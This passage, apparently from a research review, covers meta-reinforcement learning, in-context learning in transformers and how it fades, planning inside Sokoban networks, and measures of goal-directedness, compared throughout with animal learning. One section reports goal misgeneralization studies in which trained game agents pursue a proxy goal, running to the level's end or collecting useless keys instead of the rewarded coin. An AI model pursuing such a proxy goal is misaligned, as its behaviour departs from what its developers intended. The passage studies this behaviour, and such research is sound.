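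Wang and colleagues also examined the network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards it received and those it had predicted. These closely matched a planner's errors (r² = 0.89). Once the researchers removed the overlap between the planner's errors and a model-free agent's, the network's errors had no relation to the model-free agent's.

### Does the pattern prove planning?

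The lookup rule produces the same choices without predicting anything. Its four entries are to go left after a reward in state 1 or no reward in state 2, and right after a reward in state 2 or no reward in state 1. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that a simulated model-free agent can learn this rule if it treats the last trial's result as a cue for the next choice.

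The rule uses only the last trial, whereas the networks' choices also depended on earlier ones. But Akam and colleagues described another strategy, in which the agent uses earlier trials to keep a running estimate of which state is better. It has a fixed response to that estimate, going left when state 1 is probably better and right when state 2 is. Its choices look very much like a planner's, even in analyses that go back several trials. In their simplified version of the task, it also earned about as much as a planner, so training by reward would do little to favor planning over it.

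The match in prediction errors does not establish whether the network was planning, because the planner that Wang and colleagues used for comparison also kept a running estimate of which state was better. An agent that kept the same estimate and responded to it in a fixed way could expect nearly the same rewards, and so make nearly the same errors. In their 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues suspected that their network was not planning. They thought that training on more varied tasks might produce something closer to planning, and cited earlier networks that had learned to approximate a planning calculation from random mazes.

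The eleven-lever task has the same weakness. The informative lever was the same one in every episode, and the outer loop had already established that pulling it first led to more reward overall, so the network could do this by reflex. Giving up immediate reward for information therefore didn't require foresight.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a better test, in which the usual and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, the old response to a reward in state 1 becomes wrong. To test a trained network this way, the swap would have to be new to it, because a network that had seen swaps in training could learn one fixed response for each of the four combinations of better state and transition rule.

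### The Bayesian interpretation

One can work out what the best possible inner loop would do. An agent that knows the task distribution, but not which task it is in, should start with the distribution as its estimate and update it by Bayes' rule:

P(task | experience) ∝ P(task) × P(experience | task)

The agent should then choose the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the episode, counting the value of what it may find out. In the two-step task, suppose each state is equally likely to be the better one. A single reward in state 1 then raises the probability that state 1 is better from 50% to 90%.

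This calculation is usually far too long to do exactly. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that training builds an approximation of it into the network's weights. The network's activity then only needs to keep a summary of its experience, such as the number of wins and losses on each lever.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction tasks and lever problems simple enough to compare with the exact answer. The trained networks behaved much like the optimal agents, and their internal states corresponded closely enough for one system to simulate the other approximately. However, according to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), the theory holds only if the network can represent the optimal solution and training fully converges.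 The 36 networks that did not master Harlow's task show that training can stop short of this.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, examined what the network stores in memory. In one task, the network made ten choices between two levers, one of which always gave a reward. They compared an ordinary network with one whose memory they erased after every choice, but which received the current task as an input from the second choice on. Both networks guessed on the first choice and then always chose correctly, averaging 9.5 rewards. The ordinary network's memory therefore served the same function as an input identifying the current task.

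Here, "learning" amounts to recognizing which of two familiar tasks has come up. This also explains some failures. Alver and Precup cite a simulated robot that trained only on walking forward and could not adapt to walking backward. Harlow's task requires more because the network has to use a familiar rule to connect a reward with a picture it has never seen.

Alver and Precup think their view also explains the two-step result, because a network that infers its current task must model how the environment works. But the network's input includes the state it has reached, so it can infer which state is better without using the probability that each action leads there. The transition probabilities matter only for choosing the next action, and because they never changed, a fixed response was enough.

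### Learning when to simulate ahead

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a network that could plan but had to learn, through the outer loop, when planning was worthwhile. The network had 20 seconds in a small maze with a hidden goal. Each time it reached the goal, it earned a reward and restarted from a random place. A move took 400 milliseconds, but the network could instead spend 120 milliseconds simulating up to eight moves and receive the result as part of its next input. A simulation was worthwhile if it saved more than about a third of a move on average.

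Jensen and colleagues trained five networks for 8 million episodes each, on mazes drawn from 270 million possible configurations. The trained networks simulated future moves on about 30% of their steps, mostly when they were far from the goal or had just restarted. The first move of a simulated route became more likely if the route reached the goal and less likely if it did not. The networks earned less reward when the researchers prevented the simulations, or kept the same number but shuffled their timing.

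The 94 people who played the same game also thought longest when they were far from the goal or had just restarted. But across individual moves, the correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's tendency to simulate was only 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance from the goal.

This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step result, because the researchers could observe the simulations and intervene on them. It doesn't show that reward alone would create the ability to plan. Jensen and colleagues built in the simulation procedure and separately trained the network to predict its next position and the goal's location, so the network had only to learn from reward when to simulate and how to use the result. Keramati and colleagues' proposal about the cost of time would predict much the same behavior, but nobody programmed that rule into this network.

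### Language models that learn across attempts

Researchers now use the same method to train language models to act as agents. The inner loop is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the text in its input. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, which stayed in its input for the next attempt.

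Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each attempt only with its own reward. Jiang and colleagues also credited it with later rewards:

credit for attempt 1 = reward 1 + 0.6 × reward 2 + 0.36 × reward 3

If a failed first attempt reveals enough for the second to succeed and earn a reward of 1, the first gets a credit of 0.6 instead of zero, so training encourages exploration.

This raised success rates above those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of attempts, by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by 14 on Minesweeper and by 19 on a simulated shopping site. The model also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gained little from trying again. One succeeded on 53.1% of the shopping tasks at the first attempt and on 54.9% within three.

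*MAGE* (2026) extends the method to games against a pool of opponents. It bases the reward on the final episode against each opponent, so earlier episodes matter only for what the model learns from them.

These models could already learn from their input before this training began, so the experiments show that an outer loop can improve an existing inner loop. The 2016 networks started without an inner loop. Higher scores do not show whether the improved model predicts the results of its actions or has only learned good habits of exploration.

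### How close is the comparison with evolution?

Natural selection and training by reward both act on results and don't directly favor a particular way of achieving them, so either can produce a learner without anyone specifying how it should learn. The tasks above also meet Stephens's condition for the evolution of learning, because the best choice changes between episodes but is stable enough within each one for experience to be a good guide.

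Meta-reinforcement learning can also be compared to learning in the brain, as Wang and colleagues did in 2018. In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex during an animal's life, and the activity of that network then does the fast learning. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* supports this with an experiment on mice. The mice needed changes in connections in one prefrontal region to get better at learning across sessions, but expert mice no longer needed them to learn within a session. So both loops can run within one lifetime, inside the much slower loop of evolution.

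Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, is a more directed search than natural selection. It estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the reward, then changes all the weights at once. Selection can only act on useful variants once they arise, and the flies that did not improve when selected for avoiding a smell may have lacked such variants. Evolution might therefore take much longer to find a learner that gradient descent finds easily. Evolution can also explore several solutions at once across a population, while the experiments described here each adjusted one network at a time.

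Weights are also a poor match for genes. The weights specify every connection in the finished network, and researchers freeze them before testing. A mammal's genome is too small to list every connection in its brain, so it guides development instead, and the connections keep changing with experience. Learning may therefore have been more necessary in evolution than in meta-reinforcement learning, where the outer loop can write a detailed response directly into the weights.

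Unlike individuals in nature, the networks did not compete, reproduce or die. Being able to learn put most of them at no disadvantage, whereas the flies that Mery and Kawecki selected for learning became weaker competitors as larvae. Jensen and colleagues' networks are a partial exception, because time spent thinking counted against them.

Natural selection can also favor different strategies than training on expected reward does. Suppose one inherited strategy leaves three offspring per parent in nine years out of ten and none in the tenth, while another always leaves two. Training on expected reward would favor the first, which averages 2.7 offspring. But if a bad year affects the whole population, everyone using that strategy dies without offspring. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that standard meta-training produces agents that optimize only for average reward, and shows that modified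 training can make them sensitive to risk.

Finally, researchers choose the tasks and give the network a number for the reward it has earned. An animal gets no such number from its environment, so evolution had to provide it with ways of recognizing what was good for it, such as taste, hunger and nausea. These can change the value of one food without affecting another. The networks in the lever problems and the two-step task earned only one kind of reward, which never lost its value, so nothing in their training favored the kind of control that a devaluation test detects.

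## When trained networks adopt fixed responses instead of adapting

Training a network on many tasks does not guarantee that it will learn within each task. If trying things out loses more reward than it gains, a network that always makes the same choice will score higher. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) calculated when this should happen, then tested the prediction on networks trained by meta-reinforcement learning.

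### When exploring is worth the cost

The agent's lifetime consists of T choices between two levers. The safe lever always pays 0, and the risky lever pays μ on average. The program draws μ once per lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Individual payoffs vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. So σ_p measures how much tasks differ, and σ_l measures how noisy the agent's experience is.

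Suppose the agent pulls the risky lever n times, then stays with whichever lever looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

n* = the n that maximizes −n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

Each exploratory pull loses 1 on average, hence the term −n. The agent's estimate of μ after exploring is μ̂, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that this estimate favors the risky lever. If it does, the agent earns μ on average from each of the remaining T − n pulls. Otherwise it earns 0. The estimate combines the −1 that the agent expects at the start with r̄, its average payoff while exploring:

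μ̂ = (−1/σ_p² + n r̄/σ_l²) / (1/σ_p² + n/σ_l²)

The noisier the payoffs, the more pulls it takes to move this estimate away from −1. The table applies the formula to five cases.

| Variation between tasks (σ_p) | Noise (σ_l) | Lifetime (T) | How often the risky lever is better | Best number of exploratory pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 2% of lifetimes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 16% | 0 |
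| 1 | 1 | 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 16% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 16% | 17 |

When tasks differ little, the risky lever is so rarely better that it isn't worth checking. With a lifetime of ten pulls, or with more noise, the risky lever is better in 16% of lifetimes, and an agent would get more reward if it knew which ones. But by trying to find out, the agent would lose more reward than it could expect to regain before its lifetime ends. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behavior should include responses to problems that take too long to solve, as well as responses that always work. Stephens had made a similar point about environments that change faster than an animal can learn, but here nothing changes within a lifetime.

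The formula slightly undervalues exploration because it requires the agent to fix n in advance. An agent that could stop after a few heavy losses would lose less while exploring, so it should sometimes explore even when the formula implies that it shouldn't.

### Learners and non-learners

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on many combinations of σ_p and σ_l. To measure exploration, they then gave each network a risky lever with an average payoff of −1 and counted how often the network pulled it. The networks explored under roughly the conditions the formula predicts, and longer lifetimes widened the range of conditions under which they explored.

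Networks that had learned not to explore chose the safe lever even in lifetimes when the risky one was better. This behavior is closer to an inborn response than to a habit, because the outer loop had fixed the choice before the lifetime began.

Near the boundary between the two regimes, exploring and not exploring earn almost the same reward. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different random starting weights on tasks just inside the region where exploring is better. Some never pulled the risky lever, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Training improves a network in small steps, so a network that starts near the non-learning strategy can settle there even though learning would earn slightly more. One trained network is therefore weak evidence of what its training conditions usually produce.

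In the grid-world experiments, networks could explore to different degrees. They moved around a six-by-six maze with three goals they could not see. The goal with the smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest in any of 11. Reaching a goal sent the network back to the start, so it could collect the same reward repeatedly. Networks trained on short lifetimes went straight to the small reward. Those trained on longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the large one.

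The networks did worse when the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime. Those trained on short lifetimes kept collecting the small reward even when they had time to find a better one. Those trained on long lifetimes switched to the nearby small reward when too little time remained to reach a distant one. Lange and Sprekeler interpret this switch as a sign of model-based control, but the networks received the time as input, so they could have learned a fixed rule for the end of a lifetime.

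### How many training tasks a transformer needs

Researchers have asked a similar question about transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence by comparing each item with earlier ones. In these experiments it makes predictions instead of earning rewards, and its inner loop is in-context learning.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs, then had them predict the output for a new input. Each task was defined by a set of weights, w, and the output was the weighted sum of eight input numbers, plus some noise. Training used a fixed set of M tasks.

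A network could solve this by memorizing the M tasks and working out which one the examples came from. The best way to do so is to average the known tasks, giving each one a share proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The network could instead use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w directly from the examples and so works for tasks it has never seen. Even the memorizing network adapts to its input, but only by recognizing familiar tasks, as the networks that Alver and Precup studied did.

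With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they came closer to ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks made the networks more like the memorizing method. Above it, further training brought them closer to ridge regression, although memorizing would have given a lower training error. The threshold was lower for a smaller network and for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

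Whether a network keeps generalizing or starts memorizing depends on how its training tasks are distributed, as well as on how many there are. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on 256 tasks each and varied the distribution. When they chose tasks that matched a normal distribution more closely, by removing a statistical irregularity called excess kurtosis, the network generalized throughout training. Partly removing the irregularity only delayed memorization. A simpler type of network generalized almost perfectly from four carefully chosen tasks in three dimensions. A large random sample of tasks normally has few such irregularities, which is probably much of the reason that training on more tasks helps.

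*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that variety can also speed up training and let in-context learning extend to tasks that the training distribution would never produce. But in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), where agents' weights kept changing after the initial training, a little variety helped the agents learn from a series of new task distributions, while a lot hindered them.

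### In-context learning that fades

Below Raventós and colleagues' threshold, networks often came close to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a similar reversal in an image task in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their networks saw eight handwritten characters with labels, then had to label a ninth. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Since each character also had the same label throughout training, the network could instead memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters.

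The experimenters tested in-context learning by relabeling the characters 0 or 1 at random, which made the memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training error kept falling. Earlier experiments missed the decline because they stopped after 500,000 training steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of the new runs were planned to last 50 million steps.

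In-context learning faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorize and when the network was wider, but making the network deeper did not reliably help. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading, at least for as long as the experiments ran. Networks trained with this penalty memorized few labels or none.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller network and found that by the end of training it remembered which label belonged to each character, but could use that memory only if the label appeared somewhere in the input. To test this, they swapped the labels of two familiar characters. The network followed the swapped labels midway through training, but by the end it gave the labels it had memorized.

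The two strategies used nearly the same second layer and differed mainly in what the first layer did. A new network made little progress when trained on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had already switched to memorized labels. So the slower strategy helps build a part that in-context learning needs, then competes with it for the first layer. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They also found that in-context learning lasted when the matching example was an exact copy of the image to be labeled. Copying the label was then as accurate as remembering it, so switching would not have improved the network's accuracy.

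### Why the general solution comes first

It is still puzzling that a network should learn the general solution at all when memorizing gives a lower training error. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. They model the network's output as a mixture of the two solutions, with

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

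N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's error is on the training tasks than the general solution's. ΔC is how much more complex the memorizing solution is. The scale for complexity and the constants α and γ were fitted to the network's behavior. Early in training, N is small, so ΔC dominates and the network favors the simpler, general solution. As N grows, the memorizing solution's lower error eventually outweighs its extra complexity.

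Adding tasks makes memorization more complex and usually reduces its error advantage over in-context learning, so the time before in-context learning fades should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Their model also closely predicted the networks' outputs in three types of task, with only three fitted constants. They dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that networks above the threshold only become more general with training, because in their experiments even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly toward memorizing.

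Both sides may be partly right. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by K different sets of probabilities, and found evidence of two thresholds:

| Number of training tasks (K) | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizes the tasks without first learning the best general method |
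| Between about 94 and 7,000 | Learns the general method, then memorizes the tasks |
| Above about 7,000 | Learns the general method and keeps it |

The lower threshold depends on which solution develops faster. When the experimenters slowed the development of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which task it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. They also trained 64 networks with different starting weights on 94 tasks. Some soon learned the general method, while others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. This resembles the split among Lange and Sprekeler's 1,000 networks, though here it was caused by how fast the two solutions developed relative to each other during training.

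The upper threshold seems to depend on how many tasks the network can store. It is less certain than the lower one, because Gibson and colleagues estimated it by extrapolation and no experiment can show that a network would never memorize. If the upper threshold is real, the drift toward memorizing that Wurgaft and colleagues described would eventually finish only below it.

Turnbull and Simon give another reason why networks learn the general solution before the memorizing one. In their mathematical analysis, the general solution is approximately the simplest part of the memorizing solution. A learner that picks up simple patterns first will therefore generalize on its way to memorizing. On this view, in-context learning of new tasks is a sign that the network has not finished fitting its training data. The analysis covers only one kind of regression problem, so it may not apply to language.

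Small language models can also lose general rules while training on ordinary text. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web pages. By step 925, it chose "she" over "he" after phrases such as "Sue cried because" 94% of the time. By step 3,500, it almost never did, because a general preference for "he" had displaced the rule. The text still contained examples of the rule, and the overall training error did not reflect the change.

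The same model kept the rule in all nine runs on children's stories, where examples of it were much more common. Reversing the pronouns in those examples made the model lose the rule, but adding examples to the web text, at up to three times their frequency in the stories, did not convincingly restore it. Public models with 410 million parameters or more did not lose the rule, and current language models are far larger. The rule was stored in the weights, so losing it was not a loss of in-context learning.

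### Comparison with overtraining in animals

The fading of in-context learning closely resembles the textbook account of overtraining in rats. Flexible behavior appears first and gives way to fixed responses after long training, while performance on the training task remains good. In both cases, the amount of training alone does not predict the change, since many overtrained rats stay goal-directed and some networks keep adapting for as long as anyone has trained them.

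Overtrained rats and trained networks seem to become inflexible through different mechanisms. An overtrained rat can still know what the lever produces without using that knowledge. In Singh and colleagues' small network, training changed what the first layer did, and in-context learning had depended on that layer. The network also came to fail with arbitrary labels, where it had no memorized answer to override what it saw, which suggests that it had lost the ability to learn in context. Midway through training, the network was more like an overtrained rat, because it could use both in-context learning and memorization but one dominated.

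The tests also measure different things. Relabeling the characters changes which answer is correct, so it resembles changing which key a person should press more than spoiling a rat's food. The networks that labeled characters had no outcome that could lose its value, because training always rewarded a correct label.

The remedies also have little in common. Researchers can preserve in-context learning in networks by penalizing large weights, changing the training tasks or stopping training early, whereas a rat can regain goal-directed control after a surprise or a move to another chamber, without more lever training.

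A network can therefore lose in-context learning without losing outcome sensitivity. Suppose its weights store which door leads to food and which to water, and it uses this information to choose the door to whichever is currently more valuable. It could stop choosing the food door as soon as food lost its value, even if it could no longer learn a new arrangement of doors from experience. Conversely, a network could learn in context which of two levers is better by keeping a running average of each lever's payoffs, and still fail a devaluation test, as a rat relying on model-free learning would.

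## Tests of outcome sensitivity in game-playing networks

Researchers can give a trained network something like a devaluation test by changing the reward after training and watching what it does. In a video game, the easiest change is to move the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

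Langosco and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 computer-generated game levels in which the only reward was a coin, always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the networks still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

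A network that ignores the coin will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a network trained this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only mean the network was better at staying alive.

The networks had two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate rose near the end of the level, but a visible coin made no detectable difference. They then let the player pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the actor kept moving the player through it all 114 times. The critic helps to adjust the actor during training but does not affect its moves afterwards, so the actor would have behaved the same way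 even if the critic had learned that the coin was worthless.

### How often the reward has to move

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for a network to find coins anywhere. The levels had differed in layout all along, but that did not prevent the problem until the coin's position varied too.

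The two percent threshold does not hold for every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained networks on three maze games in which a simpler goal usually worked as well as the real one. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the player needed keys to open chests, and there were seldom more keys than needed. The researchers varied the share of levels that separated the two goals from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to teach the real goal in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game.

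Their explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose each level is worth between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of levels. A network that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, it can settle on the corner whenever

α ≤ ε

With the cheese elsewhere in 1% of levels, ignoring it lowers the average by at most 0.01.

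One remedy is to train more on levels where the network falls furthest short of the best possible score, a shortfall called regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that every such method they tried worked with 1% of levels in the corner game. The most flexible method worked at every nonzero share they tested in all three games, but only when the program had access to the best possible score. When the program estimated that score from the network's past successes, this method did worse than ordinary training in the key game.

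### Places and objects

A network can also respond to both the place where an object usually appeared in training and the object itself. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right part. In about 5,000 new mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after controlling for path length.

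Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network, whose activity marked where the cheese was. When they replaced this activity with activity from another maze, the network's preferred move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activation values at that stage often sent the network to a spot with no cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more effectively, so other channels were probably involved too.

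Brown and Young (2026) tested many more combinations of objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 networks to reach an object of one color and shape, then trained most of them to reach a second. They tested each network on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it. The choices were consistent enough that one score per object, fitted separately for each network, correctly predicted the favored object in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

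Shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. A network they studied, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature a network learns probably depends on the particular objects and images.

Networks also kept some of their attraction to features of the first object after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired by theories of animal learning. In a simplified version, training raises the total value of an object's features to 1 and divides any increase equally between them.

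| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Training on the red ring alone would have given "ring" a value of 0.5. Here it gets only 0.25, because "red" already accounts for half the total. The old object, the red cross, is now worth 1.25, more than the red ring that the network has just learned to reach. The real networks showed similar effects, but a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted their choices almost as well. Brown and Young trained only one network on each sequence and used a single design.

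### Moving a reward and lowering its value

Moving a coin tests whether the coin guides the agent's behavior. Devaluing it would test whether the behavior depends on the coin's current value. The table shows how three kinds of agent would respond.

| Agent | Coin moved | Coin made worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned to run right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Has learned to approach coins | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
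| Knows what coins bring and acts on their current value | Goes to the coin | Ignores the coin |

A network could approach cheese regardless of its value, much as the pigeon kept approaching a sign of food even when doing so meant losing the food. So the cheese-tracking channels show that the maze network responded to cheese, but not that its response depended on the cheese's value. Similarly, running past the coin doesn't prove that the CoinRun networks had only a habit, because they might have represented the end of the level as an outcome and aimed for it.

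A proper devaluation test was not possible with the coin and maze networks. They had no memory and their only input was the current image of the game, so with their weights frozen they could not learn that a coin had become worthless. Further training with a penalty for touching coins would not have been a fair test either, because it would have changed the response directly, as when a rat presses a lever and gets a spoiled pellet.

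The key game comes closer to testing outcome sensitivity. Langosco and colleagues trained a network with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A fixed attraction to keys would explain this, but because keys were always scarce in training, the network had little chance to learn that a key could be useless.

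A better test would use a network with memory and two rewarded objects whose values changed between episodes. The network would first sample the objects in a separate room, then enter a maze and choose a route to one of them while both were out of sight. During training, one object would never be bad when the network entered the maze. If the network avoided that object the first time it entered the maze when the object was bad, neither a practiced response nor attraction to a visible object could easily explain the choice.

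### Planning inside Sokoban networks

Some networks learn to plan without being given a planning procedure. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network with model-free methods and ran its layers several times before each move. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in procedure for simulating moves. Making the recurrent network stand still for a few steps at the start raised its success on harder levels by about 5%. Extra time would not help an agent that only looked up a response to the current board, but it might still help one that followed complicated learned rules.

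Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined such a network's activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from that activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves.

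Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed when the first version turned out to be blocked. They also became more accurate when the network had extra time.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the network's activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The best of these edits made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

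These levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels and a more precise editing method. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended 49.3% of the time, and in 82.5% of cases at least one of the alternative directions worked. Editing the player's own route worked only 7.1% of the time, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes.

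The network also walked in circles before some difficult pushes, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Training had apparently taught it to give up some reward for more time to plan. Jensen and colleagues' maze network did something similar, but its designers had given it the ability to simulate moves.

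It is less clear whether the Sokoban network compares rival plans. Bush and colleagues interpret the abandoned routes as evidence that it evaluates them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found no sign that it scores several plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Some channels store the planned pushes, and the weights connecting them encode how each move changes a position. The researchers therefore found part of a world model in the network itself, whereas the world-model theorems show only that one can work out a model from a capable agent's behavior.

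However, a devaluation test measures both planning and whether behavior changes when an outcome loses its value. In these experiments, getting boxes onto targets was always worth the same, so they don't show whether the network would leave a box alone if its target became worthless.

### Why Sokoban may favor planning

Guez and colleagues chose box-pushing puzzles that a network could not solve by memorizing what to do in each position. Their main training set had 900,000 levels, and the boxes and targets were in different places in different levels, so a network could not succeed by running to a fixed place, as it could in CoinRun. Mistakes are often permanent, so it helps to look ahead before the first push. Long plans are reliable because the whole board is visible and moves have predictable results.

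The network's design probably helped too. Its activity had the same layout as the board, and it could extend a route a little each time it ran its layers. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more ordinary network without recurrence, and in a network playing a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open how much the design and the game each matter. Letting the player pull boxes as well as push them, with everything else unchanged, could help settle this. If planning then became weaker or appeared later in training, that would be good evidence that irreversible mistakes favor planning.

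### Measuring goal-directedness

It would be convenient to have a single number for how goal-directed a network is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed one based on how well the hypothesis that an agent is pursuing a certain goal predicts its actions. For a single choice, the idea is roughly

score = average of log₂(predicted probability of the action taken) − log₂(1 / number of actions)

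The prediction comes from the best-fitting model of a goal-seeker, where the models differ in how reliably they pursue the goal. A mouse at a fork scores 1 bit if it always turns towards the cheese, about 0.19 bits if it does so three-quarters of the time, and 0 if it turns at random.

The score measures a different property from the one that devaluation tests, because a mouse with a fixed response to every position could get the top score. The score also depends on where one observes the agent. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same moves.

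Langosco and colleagues used a related method on artificial paths through a grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for a goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that wandered at random until it met a familiar path. But the method compared goal-directed agents with a very simple rule that responded only to the square just ahead. A table with one move for every square would also have produced the path to the old location.

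Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that was easier to compute. They trained classifiers to tell from a network's activity whether its training signal had been sparse or dense, and treated a sparse signal as a sign of goal-directedness. However, networks trained on CoinRun's sparse reward ignored the coin.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks optimal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure addresses this by giving a score of zero for any goal the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but this is a reason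 to test the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

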